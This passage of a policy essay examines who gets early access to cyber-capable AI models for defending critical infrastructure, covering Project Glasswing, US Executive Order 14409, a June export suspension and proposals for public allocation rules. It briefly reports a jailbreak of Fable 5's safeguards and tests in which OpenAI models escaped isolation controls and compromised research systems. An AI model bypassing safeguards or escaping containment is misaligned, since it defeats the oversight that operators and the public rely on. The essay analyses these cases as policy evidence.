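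Voluntary programmes also don't require anyone to patch. Anthropic sets no deadline for repairs in its published terms for Glasswing, and asks partners to share what they learn only "to the extent they're able". The closest thing to a deadline is the custom of publishing a flaw's details 90 days after its discovery, whether or not a patch exists. This puts pressure on the maintainer, but users bear the risk if the maintainer misses the date. Pogorelec notes that unchecked reports from OSS Scanner carry no such deadline unless Anthropic later confirms the flaw. This is easier on volunteers but puts even less pressure on anyone to act. A government could require the maker of a pump controller to fix serious flaws within a set time and tell its customers about them.

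Voluntary reporting also partly explains the lack of installation figures. Anthropic publishes what it can see and chooses when to update the ledger. When Garrity checked, the ledger had gone from May until late summer without an update. Only operators know what they have installed, and a regulator could require them to report it confidentially.

Any public scheme would still face other limits on repair. A legal deadline can't provide a waterworks with a spare controller, and an unpaid volunteer who maintains a software library in another country can ignore the deadline or abandon the project. In June, Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) quoted Amy Robertson of MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, who thought the government's 30-day early-access period might be long enough to identify some of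 the worst problems but not to prepare defenders for them. Vaibhav Garg of Comcast said many organisations can't run the models, check the findings, decide what to fix first and patch at scale. They would still lack those abilities if a public body, rather than a company, granted access.

Money from any source would help with some of this. In March, according to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others gave $12.5 million to help open-source maintainers sort the new reports and fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund in August. SecurityWeek reported that the fund's grants would pay for patching and for scanning and patching methods that other projects can reuse. Both sums are much smaller than the $100 million in credits that Anthropic offered for using Mythos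 Preview. Many partners now use those credits to write patches, but they can't use them to pay engineers to install the patches.

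## How much of the choice have governments taken over?

On 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic announced the expansion of Project Glasswing, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives US officials a part in choosing who gets early access to the strongest cyber-capable models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different legal power to make Anthropic withdraw two models it had already released. Officials have since approved organisations for early access and opened a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, but they have published almost nothing about how they make these decisions.

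### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to arrange a process that works like this:

1. Officials develop classified tests of cyber ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides whether a model passes it. A model that passes is a covered frontier model.
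2. The developer can give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, which are the organisations that get early access.

Under the order, the government's preview of up to 30 days comes before release to the other trusted partners, although CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes it as coming before public release. The preview can therefore delay the defenders whom early access is supposed to help. A full 30 days would take up between a fourteenth and an eighth of the 8 to 14 months' head start that Anthropic's estimates implied. Officials may finish sooner, and a developer could use the time to prepare its partners.

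The order contains no test for choosing partners, and lawyers at Latham & Watkins point out that it leaves "trusted partners" undefined. Early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which could justify choosing either a chip maker or a rural hospital. The order also has no rule for settling disagreements between the company and officials over which partner to choose. It creates no rights enforceable in court, so a utility that officials turn down can't use it to challenge them.

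Developers take part voluntarily. The section on frontier models states that it should not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing, but this gives developers limited protection because officials can still use any power they have under other laws. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned in June that companies could come to feel they have to comply with the review periods and the trusted-partner tier.

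One passage covers the small operators that Mussington thought Project Glasswing had neglected. It told CISA, the agency for protecting critical infrastructure, to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. That is closer to a public priority than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has published. But CISA is badly placed to carry it out, because small utilities need people as well as tools and the agency now has fewer people to send. According to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

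### A framework that only some companies have read

On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework for companies was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, staff went through it with invited companies. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that companies left out of those meetings, and US allies, would have to guess at its contents.

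*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secret framework favours large companies, because they have read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out. The disadvantage to open-source developers may be smaller than this suggests, since the framework apparently doesn't cover open models. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes it as applying to certain models whose developers don't release their code.

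Excluding open-weight models matters more for infrastructure than for competition between developers, because a strong open-weight model is what would most likely end the defender's window. Officials would struggle to control such a model even if they tried, since nobody can recall downloaded weights and some of the strongest open-weight models come from China. The framework therefore gives the government influence mainly over models that their makers were already restricting.

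Allen works for Protect Democracy, a non-profit that requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It also asked who was taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority, and it sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the order calls for only the benchmark to be classified and that officials had already shown the rest to private companies. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reported that a week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish the framework.

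In mid-September the government responded with 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 30 October it refused to release any of the 30 records it had found for a narrowed version of the request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The framework was still secret in early December.

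### What the refusal revealed

An agency that withholds records in such a lawsuit has to list them and justify withholding each one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the resulting index. It lists the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority. In the other 28 records, all emails except one letter, the government told AI companies which trusted partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model.

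Those 28 records run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework and continued afterwards. The government said the names were confidential because the partners came from customer lists that the companies had submitted.

This is the best public evidence about who chooses. If officials work from a company's customer list, that list can include a hospital chain that already buys AI models but not a village waterworks that has never bought one. The index gives only a short justification for each record, so officials may well have removed names or added others from elsewhere without it showing. But on this evidence, the government has mostly been checking the companies' choices, and the companies still decide which organizations it considers.

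*US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that at the end of June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American organisations. This is the only reported size for such a list. Anthropic said the organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure, but neither it nor the government named them.

### How much of this needs to be secret?

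Some of this information does need to stay secret. A developer that knew the benchmark's questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a list of partners would help thieves, as a list of Glasswing members would. Protect Democracy accepts the argument about the benchmark and has not asked for it. It does want the partners' names, but the government has the better argument for withholding them, at least while a model is still in early access. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their customer lists from rivals.

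Neither reason applies to the framework's procedures. An attacker would gain little from knowing how long a review takes, what makes an organisation eligible or who settles a disagreement. The government could publish these details without naming anyone, and utilities would then know how to qualify.

The government's stated reason for secrecy has also changed. In August, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the White House official said that the government would not share a document with everyone merely because it was unclassified. In October, the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information, warning in its letter of "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified some or all of the document in the meantime. But it is hard to see why disclosing a text that was merely unpublished in August would be dangerous in October,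 after several competing companies had read it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal in the documents it reviewed in early November.

### The clearinghouse for vulnerabilities

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and infrastructure operators. The White House announced it on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop several organisations from scanning the same software, check that reported flaws are real, and coordinate which flaws get repaired first and how patches reach users.

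This could affect the order of protection more than the choice of trusted partners does. When there are far more flaws than anyone can repair, as in Anthropic's open-source backlog, whoever ranks them has a large influence on which systems become safe. An agency that knew which libraries are used in pump controllers could move flaws in those libraries to the front of the queue, and could tell a maintainer that three companies had reported the same bug.

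According to a press release quoted by Protect Democracy, the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse had begun taking in and prioritising vulnerabilities by July. The White House did not name the participating companies or explain how the clearinghouse ranks vulnerabilities. Officials have not yet published any results by which to judge it.

One worrying feature of the design is its legal footing. Companies are more willing to share details of their own flaws if the law protects them from being sued for it, and that protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Congress let the law lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and then renewed it for short periods, so a company deciding whether to join can't count on the protection lasting. A senior official said at the launch that without renewal, "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

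Another problem is that the NSA has a conflict of interest when it helps to rank repairs. The agency has the expertise the clearinghouse needs, and the order requires the Treasury to consult it. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it may sometimes benefit when a flaw stays unrepaired. The order has no rule for such cases. Critics of Project Glasswing had a similar concern that Anthropic's investors might influence its choices.

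### Eighteen days in June

In early June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with strong cybersecurity safeguards. US and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), and switched off both models for all its customers.

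The letter did not explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. According to the company, the technique mostly consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, but the government did not publish its own account at the time, so outsiders had only the company's version.

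Even if the jailbreak was serious, it only partly explains the order. A way around Fable 5's safeguards is a reason to withdraw Fable 5, but a much weaker reason to take Mythos 5 from defenders whom Anthropic had vetted and deliberately given a less restricted model. Officials may also have worried that the model would reach hostile countries. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department later assessed "diversion risks".

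Access came back in two stages, the first on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to his letter. The controls stayed in force for everyone else. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners the same day. OpenAI had agreed to this limit at the government's request, and no public order required it.

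On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models. According to DW, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Critics objected mainly to the method. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no trusted, standard way to judge the risks of such a model and no proportionate remedy when it finds a problem, so officials fall back on emergency controls and private pressure. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that the government had chosen a voluntary review process only ten days before it used export controls.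 The government has a partial excuse, because the 60 days for building that process had barely begun, but it could still have asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak first. CEPA adds that the company was already in a separate court dispute with the administration, and an unexplained order against such a company will look like retaliation to many people, whether or not it was.

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model. It wanted a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

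### Does using a model count as exporting it?

US export law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Just Security, the department has fairly regularly sent these notices, called "is-informed" letters, to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. The department had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

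The letter is lawful only if Anthropic is exporting something when a foreigner uses its model. The rules treat a company's release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, showing a restricted chip design to a French colleague in Texas counts as exporting it to France.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt is a release of this kind. A user sees the answer but not the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside the rules.

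The department's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If a rival can copy a model's abilities this way, then access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The essay responds that a skilled person can sometimes also work backwards from a finished piece of ordinary software to something like its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs. That seems a good answer for ordinary users, but less convincing for a foreign laboratory that sends millions of prompts in order to copy the model.

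The letter was also weak because it cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied its ban to all foreign nationals, including civilians in countries such as Denmark. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government, judging its legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The company Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later but kept the right to reimpose them, so the legal question still matters to anyone abroad who relies on these models.

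### What operators abroad depend on

A foreign operator that wants to use an American model for defence needs the company to approve and the US government not to object. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, seems to have met both conditions for only days before the June directive ended its access.

The US government put American organisations first when it partially restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Foreign employees of the approved organisations could also use the model. For example, a French engineer at an approved power company in Ohio could use it to search the company's software for flaws, but engineers at a power company in Lyon had to wait at least four more days, until the department lifted all the controls.

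Being a close ally made little difference. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's statement, but British customers still lost access to the model along with everyone else. Governments can easily confuse access for testing with access for defence. A country whose experts test a model learns what attackers may soon be able to do, but that doesn't let its hospitals use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. NATO's reported access also depends on permission that the US government can suspend.

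Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the directive as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, because it may have reflected a genuine security concern, or a poor response to one. He is probably right about the motive, since the order also took the models from Americans. But a hospital that has planned its defences around a model has the same problem if it loses access, whatever the motive. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reported that the episode prompted calls for more technological sovereignty, meaning less reliance on other countries' technology. It also quoted critics who said the government had "taken the best models away from defenders".

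The direct loss was modest. Eighteen days is a small part of the head start, and some Glasswing members kept the older Mythos Preview. Foreign operators could still install the patches that American software makers released.

The dependence is most serious for foreign companies that make specialised equipment, because nobody else can easily search their products for flaws. American infrastructure also suffers if these companies lose access. The Siemens controllers in the August warning, for example, are German. If an export order stops a European manufacturer from checking its firmware, waterworks in Minnesota that use its controllers lose the repairs too. Limiting the list of trusted partners to American organisations is therefore a poor way to protect even American systems.

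Other countries have few good alternatives. They can download an open-weight model that no foreign government can switch off, but in July the strongest one was still well behind the best American models. They could also negotiate a promise of continued access, or at least of notice before a suspension. Anthropic got 90 minutes' notice in June. Even a month's notice would let a foreign utility finish checking the vulnerabilities it had found and switch to another tool.

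### The cryptography findings

The most recent case concerns encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Banks use it for payments, and a water utility may use it to check that a command to a distant pump came from its control room.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the US government since the summer. They told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted any further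 research limited to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

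Secrecy is easier to defend here than for the framework. A weakness in a widely used encryption method affects every device that relies on it, and replacing the method can take years, whereas a vendor can often fix a software flaw with one patch. If the companies had published the details, attackers could have started working on attacks at once. The officials and the companies also told the public the most useful part in early December, when the NSA issued a general warning and guidelines for moving to the newer standards. A rural hospital can follow those guidelines even if it isn't a trusted partner.

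Still, the discussions began in the summer and the warning came in December, so the delay may have deprived operators of several months to list their old equipment and ask suppliers about replacements. Officials presumably waited because an earlier warning would have alerted foreign governments that such attacks were becoming feasible. Outsiders can't judge whether the delay was justified without knowing when the companies made their discoveries.

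It is also unclear how voluntary the pause was meant to be. VandeHei describes a request, while *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an instruction. After June, the difference may be small, because a company that has seen officials shut down two models in an evening will hesitate to refuse them.

### A second closed body

VandeHei also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" that the companies had not yet released. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If his report is right, the government now has something close to the licensing power that the executive order disclaims. The table shows who made the main decisions when Project Glasswing began and who makes them now.

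| Decision | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to hold back a model | The company | The company, with officials able to press it or force it |
| Who first gets a covered frontier model | No such category existed | Officials clear partners drawn from the companies' customer lists |
| Who gets the lower tiers of security access | The company | The company |
| Whether foreign operators can use a model | The company | The company, unless the Commerce Department intervenes |
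| Which reported flaws to repair first | Whoever found them and the maintainers | The same people, plus GOLD EAGLE for flaws it receives |

The government has taken over much of the power to reject applicants, but much less of the power to decide who is considered. A small American utility still starts by applying to Anthropic or OpenAI, as it would without the executive order. Its chances would improve if CISA acted on the order's passage about rural hospitals and local utilities, the part most likely to change who gets protected early.

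Companies and officials now have to agree, which disperses power in a limited sense. Each can sometimes catch the other's mistakes. Officials can refuse a partner that a company favours for commercial reasons, and Anthropic publicly challenged the evidence behind the June directive. But they negotiate in private, and both may prefer to keep disagreements quiet. The officials with the most expertise work for the NSA, which is among the least open parts of any government. Trump has also chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA, to lead his new task force on superintelligence.

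An elected government still has a better claim than a company to decide whose safety comes first. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the rules, and the public can force the government to release some information. Protect Democracy's lawsuit did not obtain the framework, but it established that officials draw trusted partners from the companies' customer lists. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to private companies, so nobody could have used it to learn how Anthropic chose its first partners in April. The government's involvement has therefore made the choice slightly more accountable to Americans. Operators abroad can't vote in US elections, and for them the government's involvement has mainly added another authority that can cut off their access.

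## By what public rules could early access be allocated?

Neither the AI companies nor US officials have published rules for choosing between two good applicants for early access, so a water utility can't look up its place in the queue. A public rule would state in advance which organisations come first and why. The utility could then check whether it qualified and object if somebody applied the rule wrongly.

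### Restricting access by the danger of the model

In 2025, before any company had a model like Mythos Preview, a group of researchers proposed differential access, in which a developer tries to arrange access so that a cyber-capable model helps defenders more than attackers. They complained that developers mostly asked how criminals might misuse a new ability and rarely which defenders could use it safely. A developer that locks everyone out can leave defenders unprepared when a hostile state builds or steals a similar model.

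The scheme has three approaches, which a developer can combine:

| Approach | Suited to | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Abilities close to those of freely available models | Everyone, or particular defenders whom the developer encourages | Attackers can use the model too |
| Manage Access | Medium and fairly high risks | Vetted defenders, in tiers | Vetting is slow and complicated |
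| Deny by Default | Abilities that could give a small criminal group the power of a state | A few defenders; at the extreme, only the developer and governments | Most defenders go without |

Who should get early access depends first on how capable the model is. The researchers borrowed a scale from AISI that runs from 0, no skill, to 6, the skill of a well-resourced state. A model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another counts as a 5. The choice also depends on the developer's goal. Reducing flaws in open-source software could justify giving access to almost anyone, while a narrower goal, such as searching existing libraries, suggests giving it to particular security researchers.

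Finally, the developer rates possible defenders on criticality, which is how much others depend on them, and maturity, which is how well they could secure and use the model. The researchers call organisations that score high on both "keystone defenders". Their examples include Apple, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Linux, all of which were launch partners in Project Glasswing (Linux through the Linux Foundation). In one of their sample schemes, a developer convenes a small, trusted group of keystone defenders to remove vulnerabilities from software, which closely resembles Glasswing.

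By this standard, Anthropic's choices in April look fairly conventional. But the researchers also gave first priority to vital organisations with little capacity to use AI, such as many energy and water operators, and Anthropic named none of these at the launch.

### What happens to weak but vital operators?

Under differential access, defenders usually have to be more mature to get more capable models. Each time the models improve, a rural waterworks is therefore further from qualifying, while the same improvement may help its attackers. Defenders must also meet minimum standards, which include moderately good security, a record of resolving incidents and no major regulatory violations. A utility that regulators have punished for poor security could therefore be refused access because of the weakness that makes it need help.

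Asking for maturity makes sense because an organisation that can't protect its passwords may lose the model to a thief, and even experts can fail to contain one. OpenAI's October policy blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes tests in which the company's models ran with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. If OpenAI couldn't confine these models, a waterworks with one part-time technician probably shouldn't run them unrestricted.

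The researchers would reach such operators through equipment makers, the firms that install and monitor industrial networks, and the specialists who test them. OpenAI's April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), takes the same approach, using security vendors, sector organisations and programmes that CISA supports. This is sensible, but somebody still has to choose which intermediaries get the model, and a waterworks that can't afford any of them gets nothing.

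A small operator may also not need the most dangerous abilities. The researchers examined five well-known attacks on infrastructure, including the one that shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline, in 2021. In three of them the attackers didn't exploit any major software vulnerability, and in all five the main weakness was how the systems were set up. Colonial, for example, had a remote login that didn't require a second proof of identity. The July attacks on American waterworks followed the same pattern.

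Such operators could benefit from AI tools that list their equipment, find unauthorised connections and flag unusual traffic. These tasks don't require a model that will build exploits on request, so a public rule could restrict exploit-building quite tightly and still give small operators useful help early. This answers a good part of the objection about maturity. However, the five cases were hand-picked and may not be representative. The pattern may also change, because attackers have relied on missing passwords partly because new flaws were hard to find, and the models are making them easier to find.

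For the most dangerous models, the researchers suggest that the owner, perhaps a government, keep the model and use it to test other organisations' defences. A small utility would not have to guard or operate the model, but it would still need someone to fix the weaknesses the testers found. The testers would have to be very careful around live controllers.

Differential access is a method for developers, so they make the final choice. A public body could use the same method, but it would have to set the goals itself, including whether to protect the most people or those with the least protection.

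### Published criteria for trusted partners

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write the criteria. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish "function-based criteria" for trusted partners under Executive Order 14409. Liu argues that nobody can properly assess whether an organisation qualifies as a trusted partner without established criteria. Liu also wants outside assessors to check the government's tests of the models.

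A function-based criterion would presumably select organisations by what they do, not by their size or fame. For instance, a rule could admit any company whose equipment controls chemical dosing in drinking water, whether it has 50 employees or 50,000. It could also admit a German manufacturer whose controllers run American waterworks. Another possible test comes from Amy Robertson of MITRE, who advised in June making sure that those given early access can act on the findings and share the lessons widely.

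As long as officials work from AI companies' customer lists, published criteria would do little for a utility that isn't on one, even if it meets every criterion. To fix this, the government would have to let organisations apply to it directly.

The companies would also have to follow the criteria, and at present they can change their priorities whenever they like. In April, OpenAI said it would favour businesses whose work protects thousands or millions of other users, and would start its work on key sectors with finance. In September, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised subsidised access and gave priority to water systems, grid operators, local governments and community banks, among others. OpenAI said it was starting "where the gap is greatest". The September list is much better for the operators that Mussington worried about, but OpenAI could reverse it without consulting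 anyone.

### Precedents from the handling of software flaws

Vaibhav Garg of Comcast told the June panel covered by Broadband Breakfast that the industry needs "a public and transparent and well-coordinated process" for widening access. He compared it to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the custom of reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker before publishing it. Under that custom, everyone knows the usual steps and deadlines beforehand, and the finder sets a date for the secrecy to end.

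An access rule could copy both features. The differential-access researchers suggested that developers agree on a standard period, such as 90 days, in which major software makers could use new tools to search their own products for flaws. Officials could keep the names of trusted partners confidential during early access and publish them once the model is on general sale. But disclosure is simpler in one way, because whoever finds a flaw usually knows whose product has it. Thousands of organisations could reasonably claim early access, and disclosure offers no way to rank them.

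The US government already weighs competing interests, or "equities", in its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When an agency finds an unknown software flaw, officials decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for intelligence and police work. The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017. It names the agencies on the review board, including the Treasury and the Department of Energy as well as the NSA, and lists what they should consider: defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commercial interests, and relations with other countries. Agencies have five business days to say whether they have a stake in a case. If they can't agree, the board votes, and an agency that objects can take the dispute to the National Security Council.

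The charter is a good counterexample when officials say they can't reveal how they choose trusted partners. In it, the government published its procedure for an equally sensitive choice while keeping the individual decisions secret.

In other respects the process is a poor model. No hospital or utility has a seat on the board, and the NSA, which may want to use the flaw under review, runs the secretariat. Software makers can't object when the board keeps a flaw secret, because they aren't told. These decisions can also harm other people. The NSA reportedly used one Windows flaw for years before it told Microsoft. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack used a leaked NSA exploit for that flaw to spread through computers that still lacked Microsoft's patch, including many in British hospitals.

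An applicant for early access knows it has applied, so officials could give it reasons and a chance to respond without telling anyone else.

### Ranking two applicants

Suppose two companies want the last place in an early access programme. In this invented example, one is a cloud firm that serves 100 million people, and access would cut the yearly chance of an attack that disrupts them all from 0.5% to 0.4%. The other makes control equipment for waterworks and serves 5 million people through its customers. Nobody has properly searched its software for vulnerabilities before, so access would cut its yearly risk from 10% to 6%.

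The expected benefit is the number of people multiplied by the fall in risk:

- **Cloud firm:** 100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000 person-disruptions avoided a year.
- **Water-control vendor:** 5,000,000 × 0.04 = 200,000 person-disruptions avoided a year.

The cloud firm leads the water-control vendor by twenty to one on reach alone, the kind of measure used in Anthropic's figure of 100 million people, but the vendor leads by two to one on expected benefit. Reach is still reasonable to count, but it can put applicants in the wrong order when access would help some much more than others.

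However, the two companies would tie if access cut the vendor's risk by only 2 points. That could happen if half the waterworks did not install the patches that year, or if the vendor could have found half the flaws with a model already on sale. Nobody can estimate the yearly risk of an attack to within a factor of two, so officials should not use this calculation to settle close cases. It is more useful for catching large mistakes.

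The sum also gives an afternoon without online files the same weight as three days without safe water. If the cloud disruption lasts a quarter of a day and the water disruption lasts three days, the cloud firm's access prevents 25,000 person-days of disruption and the vendor's prevents 600,000. The vendor's access then prevents 24 times as much disruption as the cloud firm's, rather than twice as much, and this ratio still doesn't account for the fact that people can die without clean water. Officials would have to decide how much worse one kind of harm is than another, and a published rule would let the public see what they had decided.

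The same sum can also count poor security against an applicant. Suppose giving the vendor access raises by 0.1 percentage points the chance that thieves steal the model's abilities and disrupt 100 million people. Subtracting those 100,000 expected person-disruptions makes the vendor's total equal to the cloud firm's, if the cloud firm adds no such risk. This seems a better way to treat security maturity than a fixed minimum, because an organisation with mediocre security could still get access if the benefit was large enough. But the theft risk is at least as hard to estimate as the other quantities, and a cautious official could always set it high enough to exclude a small applicant.

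Small operators rank low even when officials use the better measure. A village waterworks that serves 3,000 people and could cut its risk by 20 percentage points would avoid only 600 expected person-disruptions a year, so it would rank far below both companies. A thousand such villages together would avoid 600,000 and rank above both. A rule should therefore let operators apply as a group, perhaps through an association or the supplier whose equipment they share.

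### Who would hold the list?

OpenAI has said more than most companies about what governments should require. It published its October blueprint to help put advanced AI into defenders' hands before strong offensive abilities become widely available. The blueprint calls on governments to require that AI developers, companies that host models, and organisations that use models each secure the systems they control. It also calls for stronger public institutions that would test models before deployment and support independent assessments. OpenAI's earlier blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would make the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, the main federal institution for frontier AI safety.

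These proposals are useful, and OpenAI would have to meet some of the requirements itself. But it also sells security tools, so it would gain from a public push to modernise cyber defences. Testing a model is separate from choosing who gets it, and OpenAI's April plan gave officials only a modest role in that choice. Government could "help identify" the sectors where the models would do the most good, while OpenAI ran the tiers and could downgrade or remove a user's access. A public rule would have to let someone other than the company set at least the order of priority.

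NIST seems the natural choice to write the criteria, since CAISI is part of it and the Federation of American Scientists also chose it. But NIST mainly writes standards and has little experience judging individual applicants. CISA knows more about waterworks and hospitals, so it is the better agency to take applications and keep the list, if Congress replaces some of the staff CISA has lost. The NSA could advise on threats without making the final decision.

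Appeals would need to be fast, because an applicant who won a slow one could still miss much of the head start. A small panel that took no part in the original decision could settle most cases within two weeks using written evidence, and could include engineers from the applicant's sector. An AI company should still be able to refuse an applicant it has good reason to think is an attacker, provided it explains the refusal to the panel in confidence.

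In an emergency, someone needs the power to cut off access or grant it quickly. The company has to close an approved account at once if thieves get into it, and explain afterwards. When attackers start disrupting waterworks, someone has to let defenders in before the usual vetting is complete. OpenAI did something like this after the recent attacks on US water systems, when it offered affected states and utilities access, technical help and up to $1 million in credits. A public rule could allow emergency admissions for 30 days at a time, and could require officials who suspend access to give written reasons within a few days. In June, written reasons would have given foreign defenders an explanation to challenge.

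### Would designating AI as critical infrastructure help?

*The Invisible Backbone*, a report published in August by the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the president designate AI itself as a critical infrastructure sector. It applies a four-part test from CISA, under which a sector must provide common functions, cause debilitating harm if it fails, face risks that existing rules don't manage, and benefit from the coordination that designation brings. The proposed sector would include models, data centres, specialised chips and the systems that deliver AI to users.

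The case for designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector is fairly strong. A few companies build the models that other sectors depend on, so a flaw in one model could spread to many of those sectors. The danger is also physical. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) mentions Iranian drone attacks on data centres owned by Amazon. A utility that relies on Mythos to check its software has an interest in keeping those data centres running.

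But designation protects the supply of AI and does not decide which hospital gets to use it first. It might even put small operators at a disadvantage. Johnson reports that designated sectors can get federal help, often free, such as security software, threat intelligence and incident response, and that designation affects how agencies divide their limited resources. The country already has 16 such sectors. If CISA became the lead agency for AI, as the report recommends, its reduced staff would have to support some of the world's richest companies as well as water utilities.

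Designation could help indirectly by giving the AI companies and the government a regular forum for agreeing on access rules. Even that might take a while. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson he expected a turf war over which agency would lead.

### What would a public rule cost?

The most obvious drawback is delay. At the June panel, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated that China was three to six months behind the United States. If NIST spent six months consulting on criteria while everybody waited, it could use up that entire lead. But NIST could reuse the same criteria for each new model. It could also publish a short interim version within weeks and let the companies keep admitting defenders while it worked on a better one.

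Under public rules, companies that now ask Anthropic for access would lobby over the criteria instead. Large firms have lawyers to do this, unlike village waterworks. Still, officials could publish what each company asked for, which nobody has done for the requests to Anthropic. Applicants would also exaggerate how many people depend on them and how much access would reduce their risk. Officials should therefore prefer facts they can check, such as how many controllers a company has installed and whether operators can run the equipment by hand.

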